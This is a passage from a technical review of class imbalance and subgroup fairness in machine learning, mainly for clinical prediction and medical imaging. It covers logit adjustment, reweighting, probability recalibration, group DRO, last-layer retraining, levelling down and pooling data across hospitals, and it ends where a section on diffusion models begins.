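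The fourth root in the margin-based loss comes from a theoretical argument about how well a network generalises, according to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023). The fourth root makes the correction fairly gentle, since a class with a hundredth as many examples as another gets a margin only about three times as wide.

Logit adjustment can also be applied after training, by subtracting τ log π_y from each class's raw score before picking the highest. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both the training and post-training versions. In that competition, the most common snake species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5. With τ = 1, the adjustment raises the rarest species' raw score by about 7.2 relative to the most common species' score.

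### Why reweighting fades

Class weights have a strong effect early in training, but the effect can disappear as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. At first, the weights changed how many test pictures the networks labelled "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights. The same happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences were equivalent in meaning.

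The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin z, the cross-entropy for it is roughly e^(−z). A class weight w turns this into

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

so weighting an example by w is like subtracting ln w from its margin. For a weight of 256, that is about 5.5. If typical margins are around 5, this is a big change and the boundary between the classes moves. But a network that fits all its training data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its raw scores. When margins reach 100, a difference of 5.5 hardly matters. The fixed amounts that logit adjustment adds to the raw scores should fade in the same way.

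Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect, because it penalises the large network weights that produce large raw scores. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, does not limit the size of the network weights and restored none of the effect. When a developer uses both class weights and weight decay, the two settings jointly determine how much the rare class counts, and there is no simple rule for choosing them. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formalised the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

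*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, January 2026) explains why class weights still help if training ends before their effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only by step 183. With class weights, it learned all three distinctions by step 70, and its accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

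They reproduced this in a simplified model that, like the one used to study minority collapse, treats each example's features as free numbers. In this model, the delay between learning the first and the last distinction, relative to the time needed for the first, is

√r − 1

where r is the imbalance ratio. The delay is 2.2 at a ratio of 10 and 9 at a ratio of 100. Suitable class weights keep it below 0.42 at any ratio, but the model ends up in the same place with or without them.

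The main benefit is therefore speed, which matters when developers stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The evidence is still limited. The theory covers only the training data and uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, and in the experiment the choice of digits affected how quickly the network learned the rare ones. Developers also need to hold back rare cases to decide when to stop, and they can hold back very few when a class has only ten examples.

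### After training: correcting the probability

A classifier trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients gives probabilities suited to a population in which half the people are ill. If the true prevalence is π and the share of ill patients in the training sample was s, the correction is

corrected odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [s / (1 − s)]

Suppose such a model gives a patient a 70% chance of illness, and the true prevalence is 2%. The model's odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The odds of illness are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 in the population and 1 (even odds) in the balanced sample. Multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of these two, 0.0204/1, gives corrected odds of 0.0476. The corrected risk is 0.0476/1.0476, or about 4.5%.

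If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 10%, this patient should not get treatment, although the uncorrected figure is far above that threshold. A real risk of 10% would appear as 84% in the uncorrected output, so developers can either correct the probabilities or raise the threshold to 84%, and the same patients will get treatment. Neither step affects AUROC.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected resampled models and ranked patients equally well.

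The formula assumes that the ill patients in the training data are typical of those the model will later be used on. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption often fails for rare classes, because a handful of examples cannot represent all the forms a class can take. Knowing the prevalence does not help the network recognize a form of the disease that was missing from its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) refines the correction by replacing each class's share of the training data with the average probability that the trained network gives that class. In 12 comparisons on two large image benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

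### The calibration objection

If moving the threshold is enough, resampling may be unnecessary. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of them. They used logistic regression to predict malignancy from age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour, and tested the models on 674 of the women.

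AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. With the original data and a threshold of 50%, the model detected about 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign tumours. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all raised sensitivity to around 70%, with a false positive rate of about 25%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19% did the same.

The resampled models overestimated the odds of cancer about fourfold, close to the 4.2 that the prevalence formula predicts for this dataset. For a woman with a real risk of 20%, they would have predicted about 50%. If doctors had used these models to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, the harm from false alarms would have outweighed the benefit, by the researchers' measure. In 24 simulated scenarios with logistic regression, resampling never raised the typical AUROC.

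*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six kinds of model, including random forests and support vector machines but not neural networks. When 20% or 2% of the simulated patients had the outcome, resampling almost always made the models overestimate risk. The researchers then predicted deaths within 90 days of admission to intensive care, using 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing. Every correction inflated the predicted risks, and resampling made every model except the support vector machine worse at ranking patients by risk.

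Adjusting the average predicted risk afterwards removes most of the inflation. But oversampling and SMOTE also tended to make the predictions too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a single shift cannot correct that. However, undersampling followed by adjustment slightly improved both ranking and calibration for some random forests and support vector machines.

Andersen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on ten real datasets with 605,842 patients in total. One of their models was a neural network that predicted diabetes from a survey of 253,680 US adults, 13.9% of whom had it.

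| Training data | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.098 |
| Oversampled | 0.82 | 0.173 |
| Undersampled | 0.82 | 0.183 |
| SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.160 |

Giving everyone the same 13.9% risk would score 0.120. The resampled networks therefore gave worse probabilities than this constant estimate, although they ranked people almost as well as the original. Across all the datasets, resampling clearly raised AUROC only once, from 0.88 to 0.91 in a model that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care.

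These studies tested resampling, but class weights should distort probabilities in the same way while they have any effect. Counting an ill patient 49 times in the loss is equivalent to including 49 copies of that patient. Developers sometimes overlook this. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hospital warning system whose designers rejected oversampling because it would inflate the predicted risks, but weighted the rare events about 22 to 1. That weighting will also inflate the predicted risks unless a later step corrects for it.

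The opposite mistake is to discard a good model because of its threshold. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* found that models trained without oversampling classified almost every patient as a non-case. It rejected these models as useless, even though their AUROCs were similar to those of the oversampled models. A lower threshold would probably have made them usable.

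### What image classifiers gain

The clinical studies mostly used models that take measurements such as age or blood pressure as input. An image network has to learn features from pixels, and resampling can change what it learns. Shi and colleagues trained networks on four image collections, using either ordinary sampling or batches that contained, on average, equal numbers of each class. The table shows accuracy on the rarest classes.

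| Images | Ordinary sampling | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 77.7% |
| Items of clothing | 0% | 82.8% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4.7% | 16.7% |

Changing the threshold alone probably could not have produced the gains on digits and clothing. Shi and colleagues tested this by training a network with ordinary sampling, keeping its features and retraining only the last layer on balanced data. This network did far worse on both than one trained with balanced sampling throughout, so balanced sampling must have improved the features. However, the networks were small and trained for only eight passes. Longer training might have closed part of the gap, as it did in the experiment with class weights.

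On photographs, retraining only the last layer worked best. Shi and colleagues suspected that repeating a rare picture also repeats its background, which the network then learns as a shortcut. To test this, they gave each image of a common digit one of ten colours at random, and gave all images of a given rare digit the same colour. Balanced sampling now did worse than ordinary sampling on both common and rare digits. The same could happen in medicine, where images of a rare disease may come mostly from one hospital or one scanner.

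The two fields also measure success differently. Image benchmarks usually test on equal numbers of each class and count only the top answer, so inflated probabilities don't lower the score. A doctor, however, needs to know the risk among real patients. For a yes-or-no risk score, the evidence favours training on the original data and choosing the threshold carefully. Balancing is more promising for image networks with many classes or short training, as long as developers check the probabilities afterwards and correct them using data with the true prevalence.

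### Balanced classes, unbalanced groups

None of these methods accounts for which group a patient belongs to. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, 200 showed the disease, and 20 of those came from a group that made up a tenth of the patients. Oversampling the scans that show the disease until the classes are equal would bring their number to 9,800. About 980 of them, still a tenth, would come from that group, and all would be copies of the same 20 scans.

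Balancing the classes can even widen a gap between groups. Suppose 2% of people in each group are ill, but the classifier separates ill from healthy people less well in group B (AUROC 0.76) than in group A (AUROC 0.86). The figures below assume that scores follow a bell curve, that predicted probabilities are accurate before balancing, and that the threshold is 50% throughout.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
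|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before balancing | 3% | 0% | 3 points |
| Sensitivity after balancing | 77% | 69% | 8 points |
| False positive rate before balancing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| False positive rate after balancing | 23% | 31% | 8 points |

Before balancing, the classifier treats the groups almost equally because it flags hardly anyone. After balancing, it detects far more ill patients in both groups, but it produces more false alarms among healthy people in group B than in group A and misses ill people in group B more often. Balancing does not always widen the sensitivity gap. If the classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 in group A and 0.86 in group B, balancing would shrink that gap from 55 percentage points to 16, but the gap in false positive rates would still rise from almost zero to 16 points.

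Balancing also leaves misleading features in place. *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (Zuo, Mak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses diabetes from body mass index. Diabetic patients often have a high index, and adding more copies of them to the training data doesn't change that. If healthy people in one group tend to be heavier, they will get more false alarms.

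Few studies report how class balancing affects each group. One that does, *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients*, found that oversampling lowered sensitivity (the share of deaths correctly classified) by 2.7% overall and raised the share of survivors correctly classified by 6.2%. Sensitivity fell because survivors were apparently the rare class. The changes went in the same direction in almost every patient group, but the gaps between groups could still have widened if some groups changed more than others.

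## Training methods that protect under-represented groups

Balancing the classes ignores which group of people each example comes from. Several kinds of training method use group membership to raise accuracy for the groups with the worst results. Some work well on benchmarks with a strong shortcut. Results on medical images are mixed, and some methods narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for everyone.

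### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so large groups dominate it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, L_m)

Here L_g is the average training loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a stable way to do this for neural networks. Each group has a share q_g of the total weight, and every training step first updates the shares and then the network:

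q_g → q_g × e^(η L_g), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

w → w − ε × Σ q_g × ∂L_g/∂w

If two groups start with equal shares and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, one step with η = 1 changes their shares to 31% and 69%. With η = 0.01, the same change takes 100 steps if the losses stay constant. Ordinary reweighting fixes the weights in advance, usually from group sizes, whereas group DRO can also give more weight to a large group that is hard to classify.

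The groups these methods protect are often combinations of a characteristic and a label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. Developers have to know the group of every training example, but the finished network can classify new examples without it.

### When the network fits every example

With the usual training settings, group DRO did not change accuracy on the worst-performing group in CelebA. The table compares test accuracy under ordinary training and group DRO.

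| Settings | Worst combination, ordinary | Worst combination, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

With the usual settings, both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every combination. The highest group loss was close to zero, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce, even though the network misclassified most new pictures in the worst combination. Strong weight decay or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so the network makes some training errors. Ordinary training concentrates these errors in the rare combination, while group DRO spreads them more evenly.

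Group DRO can help even without such limits, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it fails without them. In their test on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, it raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.0% to 76.9% with the usual settings.

They also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, because small groups tend to have larger gaps between training and test results. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 examples but only 0.03 to that of a group with 3,500. On the bird pictures, where the smallest group had 56 examples, the adjustment raised the lowest group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

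Sampling every combination equally often is simpler and achieved most of the benefit on images. With tuned weight decay and stopping time, it reached a worst-combination accuracy of 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 88.9% for group DRO and 47.8% for ordinary training. On a language task, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, and group DRO did 11 percentage points better.

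For all three methods, the final network was the one with the highest accuracy on its worst-performing combination in the validation data. This way of choosing is unreliable when a group is very small. If a hospital has 20 ill patients from a group and holds back five of them for validation, one patient changes the group's measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

### Penalties and wider margins

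Developers can also add a penalty for unequal errors to the training loss:

total loss = average loss + λ × |error rate in group A − error rate in group B|

A larger λ gives more weight to equality. In practice, the penalty uses the network's probabilities, because error rates change in jumps and have no useful gradient. Small batches are also a problem. If a group makes up 1% of patients and 2% of that group are ill, only about one in 50 batches of 100 patients contains an ill member of the group.

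A network that fits its training data perfectly has no errors in either group, so the penalty on unequal error rates is zero even if the groups' error rates differ widely in testing. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA and found that error rates were much more unequal between groups in testing than in training. The increase in this inequality was more than ten times the increase in overall error.

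Their method, FIFA, keeps the decision boundary further from the examples of small groups. It extends the margin-based loss for rare classes by making the margin Δ depend on group sizes as well:

Δ = C / ñ^(1/4) + δ

1/√ñ = 1/√n + α × (1/√n_A + 1/√n_B)

Here n is the number of training examples in the class, and n_A and n_B are the numbers from each group. The extra margin δ is zero for the larger group in a class, and developers tune it for the smaller one. If a class has 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, α = 1 reduces the effective number ñ from 1,000 to 37, which more than doubles the first part of the margin. But the CelebA experiments used values of α no higher than 0.01. At α = 0.01, ñ is still 921, so δ must account for most of the difference between groups.

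Deng and colleagues combined different losses with an existing method for equalising error rates. At the strictest setting, their measure of unequal errors on CelebA fell from 20.3% with the ordinary loss to 5.4% with margins based only on class and 2.8% with FIFA. Most of the improvement came from the class margins.

FIFA improved this measure but raised the error rate across classes from about 7.7% with the ordinary loss to 10.7%. These error rates are calculated from the published scores, which average the error rate with this measure. The researchers also chose the best settings using test results, which probably makes every method look better than it is, and FIFA had more settings to tune than the others. They say that many applications still need better training data.

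### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned useful features but combine them badly for a small group. Last-layer retraining tries to correct this. Developers train the network as usual, freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and label. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that this could match or beat more complicated methods on shortcut benchmarks.

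This method requires group labels only for the balanced dataset, but the rarest combination of group and label limits that dataset's size. With two groups, two labels and 20 ill patients in the smaller group, the balanced dataset has 80 patients. The last layer of a common image network has about 2,000 inputs, so it can easily overfit 80 examples. Retraining also cannot restore features that the network never learned, which may be why the method did so badly on rare digits and items of clothing in the resampling experiments.

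### Removing group information

Another approach is to train the network so that its features don't reveal a patient's group. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the group from the features. The main network learns to diagnose the disease while making the adversary's predictions worse:

total loss = diagnosis loss − λ × adversary's loss

If a disease is more common in one group, features that indicate the disease also partly indicate the group, so removing all group information can make the diagnosis less accurate. A conditional version of this method avoids some of the loss by comparing only patients with the same label. Removing group information may still help little, because a network can encode race without using it to diagnose disease.

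Class imbalance can also make such methods useless. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) tested a non-neural method that learns group-neutral features on artificial bank records. Fraud made up 1.1% of the records, and people aged 50 or over made up 4.3%. The method caught no fraud on the original data or after the researchers balanced the age groups. When they balanced fraud and non-fraud instead, it caught 57% of the fraud, but only 2% of the cases it flagged were fraudulent. Most classifiers without a fairness method also caught almost no fraud on the original data, so the rarity of fraud was probably the main problem.

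### Separate models and shared branches

Training a separate model for each group avoids a shared decision boundary but often makes predictions worse for small groups. In *Fair-Net*, Datta and Swamidass (2021) describe a compromise in which all groups share the early layers and each has a small branch at the end. One neuron in each branch feeds two outputs, one that gives the probability users see and one trained with a class-weighted loss. By the researchers' count, each branch adds only six parameters.

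One study compared Fair-Net with separate models for each group and with one shared network, using data about reoffending, credit defaults and incomes. The separate models usually did poorly for small groups. On the income data, the shared network did about as well as Fair-Net for large groups but worse for Black people, who made up less than 10% of the dataset. Fair-Net had better classification scores and calibration for these smaller groups. The study did not include group DRO, and Fair-Net's shared part had only one layer of five neurons, so the results are weak evidence about large image networks.

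The table summarises what the methods need.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group of each new patient | Main difficulty with a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | No | The network memorises its examples |
| Fairness penalty | Yes | No | Most batches have too few members |
| Last-layer retraining | For the balanced set | No | The balanced set is very small |
| Removing group information | Yes | No | The adversary has few examples to learn from |
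| Separate models or branches | Yes | Yes | The group's own part can overfit |

### Levelling down

A gap can also close without any benefit to the worse-served group. Suppose group A has 900 ill patients and group B has 100.

| | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Missed, A | Missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 70% | 90 | 30 |
| Levelling down | 70% | 70% | 270 | 30 |
| Trade-off | 88% | 80% | 108 | 20 |

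Levelling down removes the gap, but the classifier misses 180 more patients in group A and no fewer in group B. The results were worse in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022), which compared fairness methods on CelebA. The existing methods, including oversampling, penalties and adversarial training, made the networks less accurate on average for both men and women. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more for the better-served group.

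Their explanation uses the division of error into noise, model bias and variance. They argue that noise and model bias almost disappear when a network fits every training image, which leaves

gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

The training errors contain no information about this difference in variance, so a penalty based on them cannot correct it. But almost anything that disrupts training can reduce accuracy and bring the groups' error rates closer together, as in the extreme case of a classifier that guesses at random and so has the same error rate for every group.

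The claim about noise is doubtful in medicine, because patients with similar scans can have different outcomes. The main argument does not depend on this claim, because a network that has memorised its training data has no training gap to penalise, however noisy the labels are.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a method by its accuracy for the worst-served group and collecting more data from that group. Their own method, which adds artificial images, raised accuracy for the worse-served group but lowered sensitivity, so accuracy alone can mislead.

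Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, call levelling down "ethically untenable" in clinical practice. This objection is hard to answer when one patient's diagnosis does not affect another's. In the example, patients in group A lose treatment they need, and nobody benefits.

But this objection does not rule out every loss to the better-served group. In the last row of the table, the classifier finds 10 more ill patients in group B and misses 18 more in group A. Someone could defend this if patients in group B have fewer chances of a later diagnosis, even though total missed cases rise by eight. The argument also differs when treatment is scarce, as with hospital beds, because giving one group lower priority frees places for another.

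When Zietlow and colleagues divided CelebA by both gender and label, their method raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm each error causes, so a hospital should decide openly instead of leaving the choice to whoever sets λ.

### Comparisons on medical images

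Medical comparisons give little reason to expect one method to work everywhere. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 algorithms on several kinds of medical image. The methods designed to reduce bias did not significantly improve fairness over ordinary training, but the rule for choosing the final network could make a large difference. For example, a developer can save the network after each pass through the data and keep the version with the best worst-group AUROC instead of the best overall AUROC. This requires validation data with group labels, but no change to the training method.

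On CelebA, ordinary training did badly even with careful selection of the final network. One likely reason for the difference is that CelebA has a strong shortcut and known groups that contradict it, while gaps in medicine often come from unclear images, disease rates or flawed labels. In FairLex's legal tests, methods of this kind lowered worst-group performance more often than they raised it. The review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* adds that a lack of balanced medical datasets seriously hinders such comparisons.

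Zhang and colleagues compared eight training methods on 10,015 images of skin lesions, using six groups defined by age and sex. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest sensitivity among the groups.

| Training method | AUROC | Reported sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 50 points |
| Group DRO | 0.92 | 46 points |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 42 points |
| Resampling by group | 0.96 | 31 points |
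| Equalising average accuracy | 0.92 | 31 points |
| Reweighting by group | 0.97 | 28 points |
| Conditional adversarial | 0.97 | 27 points |
| CMAC-MMD (their own) | 0.97 | 26 points |

CMAC-MMD adds a penalty when training a model that matches images with text. For each image, it calculates how much better the correct diagnosis fits than the best-fitting wrong one. The penalty grows when the distribution of these scores differs between groups. The distributions combine ill and healthy patients, but 38% of lesions were malignant in men over 60, compared with 6% in women aged 40 or under. The model could therefore miss a larger share of the cancers in one group even if both groups had similar overall distributions.

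The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) presents it as evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy. The skin results support this claim when the method is compared with ordinary training, because missed cancers fell from 64 to 46 out of 379 and did not rise in any group. But the two-point advantage over simple reweighting is too small to matter. The test set had only 13 cancers in the youngest group of women and eight in the youngest group of men, so detecting one more would raise sensitivity by 8 points for those women or 13 for those men.

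The paper's counts of missed cases also don't match the reported gaps. For skin cancer, the reported gap fell from 50 points to 26, but the gap calculated from the counts fell from 28 to 20. In a second test, on glaucoma, the reported gap fell from 41 points to 31, but the calculated gap rose from 30 to 32. The researchers averaged results over three training runs, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even with CMAC-MMD, the model missed 521 of the 721 glaucoma cases, compared with 549 after ordinary training.

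### Other recent methods

*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with several small subnetworks, called experts, that all groups share. Each group has its own router, which chooses the experts that process each part of an image. DuetMoE also uses the patient's clinical records to guide this choice. A version for hospitals without linked records, DuetMoE+, instead gives more weight in training to the patients with the highest loss in each group.

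DuetMoE's clearest gain was in outlining the area for prostate radiotherapy on scans from three hospitals. The score, from 0 to 1, measures overlap with a doctor's outline. Compared with the strongest earlier model, DuetMoE raised the lowest hospital's score from 0.698 to 0.723, while the other two fell slightly, from 0.786 to 0.784 and from 0.772 to 0.761. The gap between hospitals narrowed mostly because the lowest score rose.

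Other results were less favourable. In prostate cancer detection, DuetMoE had the highest overall score, but an earlier model scored higher at the worst-served institution (0.484 against 0.457). On eye images, DuetMoE+ scored 0.852 for Asian patients, 0.856 for Black patients and 0.868 for White patients, only 0.002 to 0.005 above group DRO. The comparisons did not include simple resampling or reweighting by group, which had done well on the skin images. Both versions can also be used only when each new patient's group is known.

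In the same study, the effectiveness of older methods depended on the task. Group DRO improved on a plain network for all three racial groups in the eye test. But in a radiotherapy test that grouped patients by tumour stage, it lowered the scores of the two worst-served stages, from 0.492 to 0.481 and from 0.570 to 0.546, and raised those of the other two. Adversarial training lowered the scores of all three racial groups in the eye test.

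*FairMed-VLM* reports that average accuracy on six medical benchmarks rose from 73.1% to 78.3%, while the gap in positive predictions between groups fell from 14.2% to 6.2%. That gap is a weak test of fairness in diagnosis, however. For combined demographic groups, the methods in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* narrowed the gap in COVID-19 detection but lowered AUROC, whereas AUROC for detecting chest abnormalities stayed about the same.

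### From one hospital to another

A correction that makes a model fairer at one hospital may fail at another. In their 2024 study of chest X-ray models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that removing demographic shortcuts could close gaps between groups on data from the hospital where the model was trained. However, the models with the smallest gaps there were often not the fairest at other hospitals. Zhang and colleagues cite this study and another as evidence that fairness at the original hospital correlates weakly, or even negatively, with fairness elsewhere.

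One possible reason is that a method can compensate for local differences, such as older patients having their X-rays on a particular machine. At a hospital without that difference, the same compensation can create a new gap. Yang and colleagues found that models whose features contained less information about patients' demographics tended to be fairer in new places. This can help in choosing between models, but it can't replace a test on the new hospital's own patients.

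CMAC-MMD's benefit partly carried over to another collection of about 12,000 skin images. Its reported sensitivity gap there was 15 points, compared with 23 for ordinary training, and its AUROC was almost the same (0.76 against 0.77). On the original collection, its AUROC had been 0.97, against 0.94 for ordinary training, so the model lost all of its advantage in ranking patients and much of its accuracy. The researchers compared it only with ordinary training in this test, and simple reweighting might have carried over equally well.

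## Collecting, borrowing and generating more data

Resampling, reweighting and similar corrections use the examples developers already have. Developers can also get more examples by recruiting patients, borrowing records from other hospitals or generating artificial scans. The extra data does not always help the group that needs it. Another hospital's patients may differ from the patients the classifier will be used on, and an artificial scan can show only what its generator has learned.

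### Recruiting patients

Suppose a hospital wants 500 more scans of ill patients from a group that makes up 5% of its patients, and 2% of patients have the disease. It would need to scan about 500,000 people if it scanned everyone, or 25,000 if it scanned only members of the group. If it recruited members who already have a diagnosis, it would need only 500. But if the hospital adds no healthy members, the group will look far sicker in the data than it is, and the network may use group membership as a sign of disease.

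Specialists then have to label the scans. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) warn that collecting targeted data and having experts label it can be too expensive, or practically impossible when a condition is rare.

Online advertising is one way to reach people outside hospitals. *Creating an Empirical Dermatology Dataset Through Crowdsourcing With Web Search Advertisements* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes using it to collect photographs of skin conditions. From March to November 2023, people in the United States who searched for skin problems on their phones saw an advertisement inviting adults to contribute. Dermatologists labelled the 10,408 images collected from 5,033 people. According to the preprint, *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, 97.5% of contributions were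 genuine images of skin conditions. Of the contributors, 32.6% were not White and two-thirds were women. The mix of skin tones reflected the US population, so advertising to everyone did not produce equal numbers of images of light and dark skin.

Contributors gave their consent online. Google told them that it could use the images for its own research and products after public release. Some people who want to help medicine may not like that. Withdrawing consent has little effect once others have downloaded a photograph.

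Researchers can instead aim to collect equal numbers of examples from each group from the start. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a Stanford collection with 208 images of the lightest skin types and 207 of the darkest, with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. But only 48 of the images of dark skin show malignant lesions. If a classifier detected 38 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 66% to 88%. Researchers can use the collection to find a very large gap in performance between skin types, but it is small for training a network.

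Some groups are hard to recruit. Researchers developing *HHBSNet*, a program that outlines patches of melasma (a skin discolouration), wanted roughly equal numbers of men and women. They could not keep to this as the dataset grew to 501 patients, because about 90% of people with melasma are women. *Skin Tone Estimation under Diverse Lighting Conditions* describes a month-long South African campaign in which researchers recruited 285 people but had the most difficulty finding those with the lightest and darkest skin.

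### Pooling hospitals

Borrowed records already exist, so they are usually cheaper. But the hospital that supplies them may treat different patients, record their condition differently or have a different death rate. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tests whether the benefit of more examples outweighs the harm from these differences.

The researchers used data from 12 hospitals in eICU, a US database of intensive-care stays. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400. Then they added 1,000 patients from one of the other hospitals, or 1,000 more from the same one, and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group. The main results come from logistic regression. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the hospitals, for the best, median and worst source of extra data. "Recalibrated"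 means that they also adjusted the probabilities after training.

| Source of added data | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Without recalibration, the typical gain was about one point or less, smaller than the margins the researchers report. The same data could also help one group and harm another. At one hospital, every source raised accuracy for Black and White patients, but nearly all lowered it for "Other" patients.

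Tan and colleagues tested three rules for choosing a source of additional data in advance: pick the one with the most members of a group, the highest share of that group or the most similar patients. None of the rules reliably improved accuracy for the group with logistic regression. All three helped predict how accuracy would change for Black patients with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences of measurements, but data from other hospitals generally lowered the LSTM's overall accuracy.

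Differences in outcome rates explain part of the pattern. For any group,

|share predicted positive − share actually positive| ≤ error rate

Adding patients from a hospital with a higher death rate can make the model predict death too often. If 10% of a group die but the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. When added data reduced the gap between predicted and actual death rates for a minority group, the model's accuracy for that group tended to rise. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the gap can never exceed the error rate. To measure the gap, a hospital needs patients from the group whose outcomes it knows, and it may lack them.

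The recalibration method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with a frequency observed in 200 held-back patients. It can create ties but otherwise keeps the scores in the same order. Tan and colleagues conclude that combining good data selection with recalibration generally works best. Their averages fully support this only for White patients. For Black patients, recalibration worsened both the best and the worst results, and for "Other" patients it increased the worst-case loss from 3.4 points to 13. A group that makes up 5% of patients would contribute only about ten of the 200. The 200 also came from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, so the adjustment may not have suited the hospital where the model was tested.

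The figures for the best source probably overstate what a hospital could achieve, because the researchers used test results to pick that source. At one hospital, Black patients made up 7% of the records, or about 28 people in a test set of 400. With so few people, chance could easily make one source look better than another, although the researchers averaged over five splits of the data.

They ran a similar test on MIMIC-IV, treating emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources for predicting deaths in hospital. Changes in accuracy for individual groups ranged from −4.2 to +2.0 points. Two tables in the paper list the same changes under different ethnic groups, so it is unclear which groups gained.

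Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the 2024 study of chest X-ray models, advises hospitals to train on their own data whenever they have enough, according to MIT. Hospitals often won't have enough data on a small group of patients. A hospital can then train one model on local data and another on pooled data, and compare them on its own patients from that group.

Developers can also borrow a pretrained model instead of patient records. The model has already learned general features, so it needs fewer local examples, and a hospital does not have to share its data. But pretraining on huge collections has not removed performance gaps between patient groups in medical imaging.

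### How a diffusion model makes a scan to order

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image. During training, the computer mixes a real scan x₀ with noise ε:

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε

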